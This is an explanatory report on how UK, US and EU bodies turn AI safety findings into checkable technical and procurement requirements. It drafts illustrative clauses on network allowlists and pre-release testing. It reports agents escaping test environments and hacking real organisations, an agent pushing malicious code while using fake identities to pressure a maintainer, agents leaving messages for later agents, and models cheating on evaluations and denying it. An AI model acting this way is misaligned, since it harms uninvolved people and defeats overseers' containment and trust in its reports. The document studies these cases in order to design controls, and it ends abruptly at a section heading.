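# Developing AI safety requirements: how government bodies turn safety research into technical and procurement requirements

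## What a safety requirement is and which government bodies write them

A safety requirement for artificial intelligence (AI) states what a developer or supplier must do, achieve or show, in terms that someone else can check. Governments have been working towards such requirements since 2023, when the UK and the US each founded a public body to test the most capable AI models. According to *AI safety*, a briefing for the House of Commons (Rough, 2026), the UK government takes "AI safety" to mean preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether accidental or deliberate. Requirements have to be definite even though, as Rough notes, people still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

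One research finding, stated three ways, shows the difference this makes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models, whose parameters (weights) anyone can download, with those of closed models, whose developers keep them private. Stated as a research result, the finding is that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, that gap was six to ten months.

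Put as advice, the finding might become: developers should test a model's hacking ability before they publish its weights, because nobody can recall a download. That is sensible, but a developer could spend one afternoon on testing and fairly claim to have followed it. A requirement leaves less room. No government has adopted the following text, and its figures are only illustrative:

> At least 30 days before publishing the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a developer shall have an evaluator independent of the developer run the reference set of cyber tasks on the model with its safeguards removed. The model shall complete no more than 20% of the tasks in the hardest tier. The developer shall send the evaluator's report, with the logs of every run, to the national AI safety body.

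### The parts of a requirement

The text specifies who must act, by when, what they must do, to what standard, and what evidence will show that they did it. The advice left each of these points open to argument. A deadline of "before publication" alone would allow a test on the last evening. The safety body needs the logs to tell whether a model failed a task or its software tools crashed halfway through. The text includes the clause about safeguards because anyone who has the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing.

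Even this version leaves a drafter to decide whether a company that takes someone else's open model, trains it a little more and republishes it counts as "a developer" of a model above the limit. AISI's finding covers only how quickly open models catch up, so somebody would also have to decide, and defend, whether 20% is a dangerous score and whether 30 days is a long enough wait.

Officials often make statements that fall between advice and requirement. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, tells developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." It is clear who should act and what they should do. But the statement sets no level for adequate control and doesn't require developers to show that they have achieved it, so a developer who releases a system can always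 claim to have complied.

Technical standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. A developer has to meet every requirement that applies to it before it can claim to meet the standard, but it may decline a recommendation, ideally with a reason, and still make that claim. Neither word creates a legal duty by itself. A "shall" in a voluntary standard binds only those who say they follow the standard, unless it is also written into a contract, where it binds the supplier who signed.

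### Basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed figure for size or training compute, because the boundary moves as the technology does. This definition is better for an analyst but less useful to a company that needs to know today whether a rule applies to it, so drafters often use a number instead, such as the 10²⁵ operations in the example.

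That number is a threshold, a value that decides whether a requirement applies. The 20% is a pass mark, the test result that counts as meeting the requirement. If a government raises the threshold, fewer developers have to meet the requirement, whereas raising the permitted score keeps the same developers covered but lets them pass with a more dangerous model.

A control is any technical or organisational measure that reduces a risk, such as cutting a model off from the internet while it runs. A safeguard is a control meant to stop people from misusing the model, such as a filter that blocks requests for malware. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Red teaming is adversarial evaluation, in which testers look for weaknesses in the system and ways to misuse it. Some evaluations measure uplift, which is how much better people perform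 a task with AI than without it. An uplift study might give two groups of novices the same laboratory problem and let only one group use the model.

Evidence that a developer has met a requirement varies in strength. The weakest is self-attestation, the developer's own statement that it complies. A report from an independent evaluator is stronger, but it covers only what the evaluator tested. The most demanding is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Safety cases are useful because tests have limits. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), AISI's founding paper from the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, warned that evaluations may fail to find the limits of a model's capabilities or to show that its safeguards work.

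### Requirements on an organisation, a model and a product

Some requirements cover how a developer operates, such as who may copy a model's weights, how fast staff must report an incident, and what protection employees have after raising a concern. An assessor checks these by reading documents, interviewing people and inspecting systems. Other requirements cover a model's behaviour and abilities, which the assessor checks by evaluating the model. A government department usually buys a model as part of a product, typically with search tools, filters, user accounts, stored data and a support contract, and it can set requirements for the whole product.

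Success at one level is poor evidence of success at another. A model that reliably refuses to write malware in laboratory tests may still disclose personnel files once a department connects it to its document store. Guidance from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, summarised in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), recommends testing the entire system in realistic environments that mirror real use, and measuring how it reached an outcome as well as the outcome itself.

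Requirements on a product also come too late to cover a developer's internal use of a new model, which may begin well before anyone can buy it. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including one in controls on internal deployment and training. Only a requirement on the organisation or on the model itself could fill that gap.

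### The bodies and their powers

An AI safety body is a government organisation that tests advanced AI and advises on its safety, usually without power to compel developers. Such bodies are now fairly common. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026 and found that most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% of the countries had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

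The British government founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 to evaluate advanced AI systems, carry out foundational safety research, and help governments, companies and researchers exchange information. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said that the institute is "not a regulator", does not designate any system as safe, and takes no responsibility for decisions to release a model, and that companies share information with it voluntarily. Its early testing priorities covered misuse, the strength of safeguards, loss of human control, and social harms such as biased outputs. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

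AISI has substantial capacity to test AI models. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament, said it had more than 100 technical specialists and confirmed that they were evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. AISI also publishes research and software, including Inspect, a free evaluation tool that several other national institutes use. But it cannot compel developers to do anything. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, recount a Politico report that in autumn 2026 the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Testing stopped until access resumed 17 days later, and no British law prevented this.

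The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among its ten gaps. The government took a partial step towards filling this gap on 19 October 2026, when it tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment would help the government establish how AI-related cyber incidents happen, with detailed regulations and consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in the critical comment piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets the clause much more broadly, as giving wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models. The amendment had not changed AISI's position by mid-November, when Cavanaugh and Camilleri still described the institute as reliant on developers'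 goodwill.

**CAISSI.** The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It took its present name after an order of 29 September 2026 required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Terrill (2026) notes in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate. The new name does not mean that the centre moved to working on more advanced systems.

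NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a centre that develops guidelines, helps industry write voluntary standards, makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The centre is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. This list of examples is open-ended, but it does not name loss of control, one of AISI's original priorities. CAISSI also examines foreign models for security flaws and hidden backdoors, and has published an assessment of GLM-5.2, one of the two Chinese models in AISI's comparison.

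CAISI's mandate does not let it order a developer to hand over a model or delay a release. Alongside its technical work, the centre must represent US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Officials abroad who want to use a CAISI test method in a law may therefore find the centre arguing against that law.

**The EU AI Office.** The European Commission created the AI Office in 2024 to help apply the EU's AI Act. Unlike AISI and CAISI, the Office enforces law. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a provider to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the market. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office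 also publishes guidance, which developers read knowing that the Office can open a case against them.

The US General Services Administration (GSA) arranges purchasing for federal agencies. It can write duties into the contracts that suppliers must sign to sell to the government, though it has no general authority over AI developers.

The AI Security Institute lists ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES): the UK, the US, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Kenya, France and the EU. China is not a member. The members set up the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with the US institute as first chair. At the launch, NIST listed four priorities for the network, which were safety research, best practice in testing, common approaches to interpreting results, and wider inclusion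 of other countries. The network took its current name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of evaluation, with the UK as coordinator. The British and American institutes also dropped "safety" from their names within the same year.

NAAIMES tests nothing on its own authority and has no power over developers, but it can get its members to agree on testing methods. Whether a model meets a pass mark can depend on the method used. If two evaluators run the same cyber tasks on the same model, but one allows it ten attempts and better tools, that evaluator might report 30% and the other 15%. Under the illustrative requirement above, the model would pass one evaluation and fail the other. The network's first best-practice document, which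 the AI Security Institute announced at its 2026 meeting in Seoul, addresses this problem by advising outside evaluators on how to choose benchmarks, keep settings and scoring comparable, draw out a model's best performance, and keep proper logs.

### The forms a requirement can take

The same safety requirement can be optional or binding, depending on the document that contains it. A guideline is published advice that no one is legally required to follow. In a voluntary agreement, a developer promises to act on the requirement, as in the safety pact that President Trump unveiled in September 2026 (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). A technical standard is a specification that participants in a recognised standards body have agreed on, and it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. A contract term binds the supplier that signs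 the contract, while a law binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they agreed to it.

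## Turning a research finding or an incident into a requirement

Government bodies usually start from a research finding or an incident when they write a safety requirement. The drafter then has to state the harm, describe how it comes about, find where a control would interrupt it, check the evidence that the control works, write the requirement, name the evidence that would show compliance, and set the scope and exceptions. The order matters because if the drafter misreads the cause, careful wording will not fix the requirement.

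### The 2026 incidents and the official response

In summer 2026, several companies found that AI agents being tested had acted against real outside systems. An agent is an AI model connected to software tools so it can carry out a long task without a person directing each step. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the companies whose models escaped test environments and hacked real organisations. Many researchers at the companies thought that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have happened.

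AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an incident in its own testing. In July, AISI staff ran a hacking challenge 122 times, using seven models. They gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most that the models could do. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

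AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and committed to tighten controls on internet access, monitor tests as they run, and reassess how it designs evaluations. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that all three changes were in place and that most testing could resume.

Two weeks later CAISSI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly published ten voluntary practices. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) groups them into five stages. The table compares each stage with what AISI did in its own incident, which happened before the practices were published.

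| Stage | Key practices | AISI's incident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff | AISI isolated the agents from its own systems but left the internet open |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and securing the monitors | General security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, three days after the activity began |
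| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence; 6. Mitigation and shutdown | Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert, then reviewed all 122 |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before restarting | AISI held back its riskiest tests until it had made the three changes |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Informing the public | AISI contacted GitHub, the platform involved, and other affected parties, then published its report |

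The agencies built on guidance that security teams already know. Most of the detailed measures carry a code from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a catalogue of security outcomes that many organisations use to organise their own checks. The measure on network access, for example, is coded PR.IR-01, with "PR" standing for the framework's "Protect" function. A company that already audits itself against the framework can therefore add the new measure to an existing entry and reuse some of its evidence. The agencies also drew on NIST's incident-response guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues). NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists an update to that guide among the areas for future work identified at a May meeting of more than 400 participants.

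Some of the new material has no obvious place in the older framework. Of the ten measures on technical controls, only measure 1.3, which advises operators to tell agents the limits of their task, has no reference to earlier guidance.

### Stating the harm

In this case, the harm could be stated as an AI agent under test deceiving people who have not agreed to take part, or breaking into or damaging their systems.

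Drafters often name the event instead of the harm. The companies on Johnson's list described their incidents as escapes from test environments, or sandboxes. AISI's agents used an internet connection that AISI had deliberately given them, so they did not escape. A drafter who started from the word "escape" would require stronger sandboxes, and AISI could have met that requirement in July without preventing what happened.

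Official definitions need similar care, because their writers may have had another purpose in mind. NIST, NSA and CISA define an "SI control incident" as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator has set to define the task or maintain human oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it. An occurrence can count as an incident even if nobody outside the organisation notices any effect. A near miss is an occurrence that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

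The definition covers "implicit" policies as well as explicit ones, and AISI's case probably falls under it only because implicit policies count. Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, cites AISI's technical report as showing that the institute had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. If the definition covered only explicit rules, an operator in AISI's position could argue that its agents had broken none.

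"Uninstructed" is harder to apply. The agencies treat an action as instructed if it results from a prompt injection, meaning hidden instructions that an attacker plants in material the agent reads. This distinction makes sense for an investigator who wants to know whether the agent or an attacker was at fault, but it doesn't help the person whose system the agent damages. In AISI's incident, one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. It is unclear from the definition whether the first agent was an "adversarial source", and therefore whether the later agents acted uninstructed.

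A requirement to report control incidents would have to resolve this, but a requirement to restrict network access can leave the word out, because the restriction works the same way no matter who gave the instruction.

The agencies also distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. One event can be both. But an agent that makes an unauthorised payment might cause no cybersecurity incident, in which case a company that reports only cybersecurity incidents would leave the payment out.

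### Describing how the harm comes about

AISI identified several contributing causes. The task was difficult, and the agents kept looking for ways to complete it. In several runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the intended task. The agents had open internet access, and nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone. AISI had judged open access acceptable for earlier, weaker models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It monitored its systems in general but had not built anything to monitor the evaluation specifically.

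A requirement should address more than the cause that is easiest to fix. Faulty prompts do not fully explain the agents' behavior, because in some runs agents behaved the same way even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. A rule requiring evaluators to check their prompts would be worth having, but it would leave much of the problem in place.

Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but this isn't a reliable estimate of how often agents attack outsiders in tests. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, some agents built on what others had left behind, and the test settings were unusually permissive. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other conditions. It is also uncertain when the agents understood that their actions were real.

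Research can fill some of this gap. On 21 July, a week before the alert, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In September it found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra engaged in unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than previous OpenAI models had. These attacks reach victims through software they rely on. The July incident showed that such behaviour can affect real people, and the simulations give a drafter some reason to expect it to continue in the next model.

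### Finding the point where a control would interrupt it

People could intervene at several points in this chain. Developers could train models to respect limits more reliably, evaluators could set better tasks or give clearer instructions, and operators could restrict the network or watch each run. A good requirement targets a step that every version of the harm depends on and that the organisation subject to the requirement controls. The control it requires should also keep working when the model misbehaves.

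The network connection does well on all of these criteria. An agent needs a connection to target an outsider online, whatever leads it to do so. Instructions take little effort to write and are worth including, but they work only if the agent follows them. The developer mostly controls how the agent is trained, so a requirement on outside evaluators can do little to improve training.

A requirement on AI developers can't oblige outsiders to be vigilant, though after some incidents a drafter may be tempted to rely on whatever stopped the damage. In July, the maintainer turned down the malicious code, and a member of the public opened suspicious code only inside an isolated environment. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

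Live monitoring is a useful second control, but it acts only after an agent has started to do something wrong. AISI staff ended the runs within an hour of the alert, so AISI would have complied with a rule that allowed one hour from alert to shutdown, even though the activity had begun three days earlier. The agencies also caution against relying on AI systems alone for monitoring. Johnson reports, however, that Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation organisation METR, told Congress that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models under test, because people could not read the volume of data.

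Drafters can easily overlook the drawbacks of a control soon after an incident. AISI gave its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. If evaluators cut off all access, they may underestimate what a model can do, making any other requirement based on that measurement less reliable. AISI says its new network controls aim to keep the tests realistic while constraining the agents.

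### Checking the evidence that the control works

Network restrictions are ordinary security practice, and AISI's experience provides some evidence, but not much, that they work here. The institute already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, and the incident occurred in the one type of test without them. However, those other evaluations used different tasks, and when AISI published its report it was still auditing past tests for similar behaviour that staff might have missed.

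In the companies' incidents, agents got out of environments that were supposed to contain them. According to Johnson, cybersecurity experts found that the companies' test environments lacked both proper technical controls and outside monitoring tools. The incidents show the limits of restrictions that exist mainly on paper, and the evidence is much stronger for well-built restrictions that somebody has tested.

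A drafter should also ask what a study tested the control against. In October AISI assessed whether removing dangerous material from the training data could make open-weight biology models safer. It found that the filtering was effective and selective, but that its effects might not last if someone trained the model further. A drafter who overlooked that limitation might require filtering for open-weight models without accounting for the fact that anyone can retrain them.

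Containment controls have to hold against agents that keep improving. In April AISI placed an open-source agent, OpenClaw, inside a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name and inferred who one of its human operators was. NIST, NSA and CISA accordingly advise operators to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently. They also advise having both people and AI systems attack the controls before use, but would allow AI systems to do so only where a stray action could not harm critical systems. Evidence that a control held against last year's agents therefore needs renewing, so the requirement should include a test that operators repeat. Whether a control is mature enough to require is a separate judgement.

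### Writing the requirement

Neither government has taken this step. AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" and hopes that best practice could later inform formal technical standards. The American practices are voluntary too. Practice 1.5 covers the control in question: "Limit SI agent network access, via a strict allowlist where possible." An allowlist names the only connections that a system may make. Under the practice, operators should also send any access the agent needs through a monitored gateway.

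This is reasonable advice, and most security engineers would know what to do with it. An assessor would struggle to fail anyone under it. The following version is illustrative, as are its figures:

> Before starting a training or evaluation run with an AI agent that can run code or use online tools, the operator of the run shall block every network connection from the agent's environment except those on a written allowlist. The allowlist shall state each connection's destination, the actions permitted there and why the task needs them. A named person outside the team conducting the run shall approve the allowlist. The operator shall route every permitted connection through a gateway that the agent cannot alter. The gateway shall record all traffic and end the run automatically if recording stops. Before the first run, and after any change to the agent, the environment or the allowlist, the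 operator shall attempt at least 50 connections or actions that the allowlist does not permit. The gateway shall block all of them. The operator shall keep the allowlist, test results and traffic records for 12 months and give them to the national AI safety body within five working days of a request.

The requirement replaces "limit" with "block every network connection except", because any restriction would count as a limit. It also drops "where possible", which would let the operator decide what is possible. Operators with a good reason to depart from the rule need a stated exception with its own conditions. The requirement also assigns the duty, which the practice left unassigned, to whoever operates the run. That may be a different organisation from the model's developer.

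The requirement replaces "strict" with a description of what the allowlist must contain, most importantly which actions it permits. AISI had given agents internet access so that they could download the tools they needed, and GitHub is a common source of such tools. An operator could put GitHub on a short allowlist that looks strict and still leave an agent free to submit malicious code there. A list that permits downloads but forbids posting blocks the harm that occurred. An operator might do even better by keeping copies of the necessary tools inside the test environment and allowing no outside connection.

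The text requires an outside approver because AISI found that it had applied an old judgement about internet access to more capable models. Someone with no stake in finishing the evaluation must now review the decision. The text also replaces "monitored" with two functions that an assessor can observe: recording traffic and ending the run when recording fails. Live detection of suspicious behaviour is a separate requirement, so that an operator can't use success at one duty to hide failure at another.

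Practice 1.5 has no equivalent of the connection test or the duty to keep records. The test draws on the agencies' separate advice to attack controls before using them. Fifty attempts is an arbitrary number, and choosing a defensible number is part of setting pass marks.

*Operationalizing AI Guidance*, published in April 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is a useful check at this stage. CSET collated more than 1,200 resources to help organisations turn broad AI guidance into practical steps. For each step, the report covers what to do, when in the system's life to do it, and where it applies, from the whole organisation down to the data or the model. It also identifies which teams are likely to carry out the step, points to resources on how to do it, and links it to the recommendation that explains why. Practice 1.5 is clear about what to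 do but largely leaves open when to do it and who should do it.

CSET wrote for organisations that want to follow good practice, so a drafter has to add what a willing reader can do without, namely what result counts as success and how to prove it. The "why" should appear beside the final text, because a note linking the clause to the July incident and to PR.IR-01 would help a later reviser see which parts the case depends on.

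### Naming the evidence of compliance

A drafter should decide what will count as proof while the wording can still change, because some duties turn out to be impossible to check. For the clause above, an assessor could ask for the approved allowlist, a copy of the gateway's settings, the connection test results and the traffic records. Their dates should show that the approval and tests came before the run.

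A common mistake is to accept a written policy as evidence that a control is operating. An operator can have a good rule on network access while the gateway that should enforce it is switched off. The settings and records are better evidence, but they are incomplete. A gateway records only the traffic that passes through it, so a connection by another route wouldn't appear in its logs. The connection tests, which start from inside the agent's environment, partly cover that gap.

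The records may also contain malicious code, personal data or details of an unreleased model, so the requirement has to specify who may see them. Otherwise, operators will have good grounds to withhold them.

### Setting scope and exceptions

NIST, NSA and CISA wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents "on long-horizon tasks with limited human supervision", but added that the practices may also apply to deployers. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) describes a particular focus on models before deployment and on those with reduced safeguards. That focus fits the evidence, since AISI had disabled safeguards in its tests. A rule limited to products on sale would not have covered AISI's incident.

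This wording would cause arguments as the scope of a binding rule, though, because "highly capable" and "long-horizon" have no agreed limits. The rewritten clause instead applies to any agent that can run code or use online tools, which an assessor can establish by examining the system. This scope is broad enough that a university group testing a small, weak agent would also have to comply. A drafter might reasonably exempt such groups with a capability threshold.

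Drafters who see frontier developers as the source of the risk may leave out everyone else who runs their models. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents probed Epoch's website and impersonated staff during an alignment evaluation by another organisation, Trajectory Labs. The agents accessed no private data. A duty on developers alone would not cover an evaluator such as Trajectory Labs, so the clause refers to the operator of the run. It should also apply to government evaluators such as AISI.

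Some tests will need wider access. AISI now treats internet access as a decision that its staff must actively justify, where previously it was the default in this type of test, and an exception could follow the same principle:

> The operator may permit connections beyond the allowlist for a single evaluation if a senior officer records why a closed environment cannot produce the result, sets an end date, and assigns a person to watch the run and stop it if necessary. This exception does not permit actions against anyone who has not agreed to take part.

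The last sentence keeps the exception from undoing the requirement's protection. Without an end date, a permission granted for one difficult test tends to become the normal setting.

### Prescribing a control or an outcome

The clause above mostly prescribes a control. A drafter could instead require the outcome and leave the method to the operator. For example, AISI (2026) said on 23 October that a test environment has to stop models from doing harm, however they behave. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework also sets out outcomes. One of them, PR.IR-01, is protecting networks and environments from unauthorised access and use, and practice 1.5 names an allowlist as one way to do this.

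Prescribing the control lets an assessor check it before anything goes wrong. Operators, including small evaluators with no security research team, know what to buy and build. Two assessors looking at the same gateway should reach much the same verdict.

But a prescribed control can go out of date, and an operator can install it exactly as required while new dangers emerge that it doesn't cover. NIST, NSA and CISA expect implementation details to keep changing as new technical solutions appear. A rule written around last year's test environments might even stop an operator from adopting a better design.

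An outcome rule avoids much of this. It stays valid when methods change and leaves the choice of method to the people who know the system best. It also covers routes to harm that nobody foresaw, such as agents leaving public messages for one another. But compliance is hard to prove. Suppose, for simplicity, that every run had the same independent 10-in-122 chance of trouble. An operator who carried out ten runs would see nothing wrong about 43% of the time, and could sincerely report that the environment was safe. Poor monitoring also leads to fewer reported incidents, so a rule that counted only known harm would reward it.

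A safety case is one way to make an outcome checkable in advance, because the developer has to argue from evidence that the harm will not occur. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company treats full safety cases as an aspiration and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Safety cases also demand more of the government body, whose staff have to find the weak points in the developer's argument.

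For network access, the case for prescribing a control is currently stronger. The control is familiar, its failure is easy to demonstrate, and the July incident showed what can happen without it. An assessor can use the connection test before a run to verify a limited outcome, that no forbidden connection succeeds. A drafter could also let an operator use a different control if it passes the same test and the safety body agrees in writing. This would allow better designs and still give other operators a definite instruction to follow.

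## Which requirements are feasible now

A network allowlist is a reasonable requirement because engineers know how to build one and an assessor can test it by trying to get past it. Nobody can yet build to order a model that has no inclination to attack outsiders, or check whether a model has one. Most proposed requirements fall between these two in feasibility.

### Four tests of feasibility

A requirement is feasible if it meets four conditions. First, someone can measure the property it concerns, and a second tester would get much the same result. Second, a control exists that improves the property, since otherwise a developer that falls short can only stop. Third, an outsider can verify the result without relying on the developer's word. Fourth, the organisations covered can bear the expense, delay and lost usefulness that come with complying.

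An emergency stop for research models is an easily feasible requirement. In November 2026, OpenAI described a mechanism that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The control exists, a frontier developer already pays for it, and an assessor can test it by requesting a stop and measuring how many seconds it takes.

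Feasibility also depends on how much the requirement demands. It usually becomes feasible to require developers to do something well before it is feasible to require a particular result. For example, any competent team can spend 100 hours attacking a model's safeguards, but few developers could honestly promise that the safeguards would withstand those attacks. The table gives a judgement for each kind of requirement, based on the evidence available in early December 2026.

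| Requirement | Measurable? | Control exists? | Outsider can verify? | Cost bearable? | Feasible now? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety documentation | Yes | Yes | Yes, though harder for its accuracy | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reporting | Yes | Yes | Partly; silence is ambiguous | Yes | Yes |
| Protection of model weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the attacker | Yes, against a named class of attacker |
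| Access limits and logging | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing before release | Yes, until models solve the test | Yes | Yes, with access to the model | Yes | Yes |
| Adversarial testing of safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A stated level of safeguard strength | Partly | Yes | Partly | Probably | In part |
| Monitorability | Partly, and improving | Partly | Partly | Unclear | In part; measuring it is feasible |
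| Safety cases for training runs | Partly | Partly | Partly | Unclear | In part |
| Proof that a model's aims are sound | No | Partly | No | Unknown | No |
| Certified probability of catastrophe | No | Partly | No | Unknown | No |

### Documents, reports and access

Many developers already write safety documentation, so doing so is evidently feasible for them. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frontier safety policies, and four more joined later. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted twelve companies with published policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and NVIDIA. An assessor can quickly check that a policy exists and covers the right subjects, but needs operating records to tell whether the company follows it.

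Incident reporting is hard to check from outside, because an outsider who receives no reports can't tell whether the developer is safe, monitors badly, or is withholding reports. The October practices from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to retain evidence as well as notify government. The agencies were right to recommend both, because an assessor can then sample the logs for incidents that the developer should have reported.

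Protecting model weights is mostly ordinary security engineering. A developer can restrict who can copy the files, encrypt them and monitor for large transfers out of its data centres, and an outside team can test these defences by trying to steal the files. But defences that stop a criminal gang may not stop a foreign intelligence service, and stopping the latter costs far more. A requirement that specifies the type of attacker is therefore easier to cost and check than one for "strong" protection.

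Access limits have the best evidence of any requirement in the table. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI now trains models in environments without an internet connection, and that its systems automatically stop the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presents such sandboxing as one layer of protection alongside alignment training, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Adding controls late can take considerable time and staff. The pause in AISI's riskiest cyber tests lasted from August until late September 2026 and occupied several of its teams, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI could absorb that delay, but a small evaluator that depends on testing contracts might not be able to.

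### Testing before release

Testers can measure some dangerous capabilities well enough to support a requirement. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, includes a result from an uplift study on recovering viruses in a laboratory. Non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

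Odds are easy to misread as probabilities. If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, the result would imply a success rate of about 54% with AI (interval roughly 41% to 66%). Even at the low end, AI would double the number of people who could write a workable protocol.

Testing also leads to repairs. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through evaluations before deployment.

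Tests become less informative as models improve. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on the institute's hardest cyber range. Zero Energy is a simulated network that models try to break into, with stronger security controls than AISI's earlier range and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their cyber safeguards disabled, succeeded in every run they completed. A test that every new model passes can show that a danger exists, but not whether the next model is more dangerous. A requirement should therefore refer to a test set that the safety body keeps up to date rather than name a single test.

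Cheating also distorts scores. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI caught five frontier models cheating on cyber tasks, and that most of them did not admit it when asked. A score is therefore weak evidence without the full record of the run, and asking the model how it got the answer doesn't make that evidence stronger.

The network's members agree on less about methods than its publications might suggest. In their July 2026 best-practice document, the members of NAAIMES (2026) left out adversarial testing of safeguards and referred readers to other work for questions about testing agents, such as sandbox configuration. At the Seoul meeting, according to the AI Security Institute, members were still raising open questions about how to evaluate agents. A government can require both kinds of test today, but it has to specify more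 of the method itself.

#### AISI's October agenda

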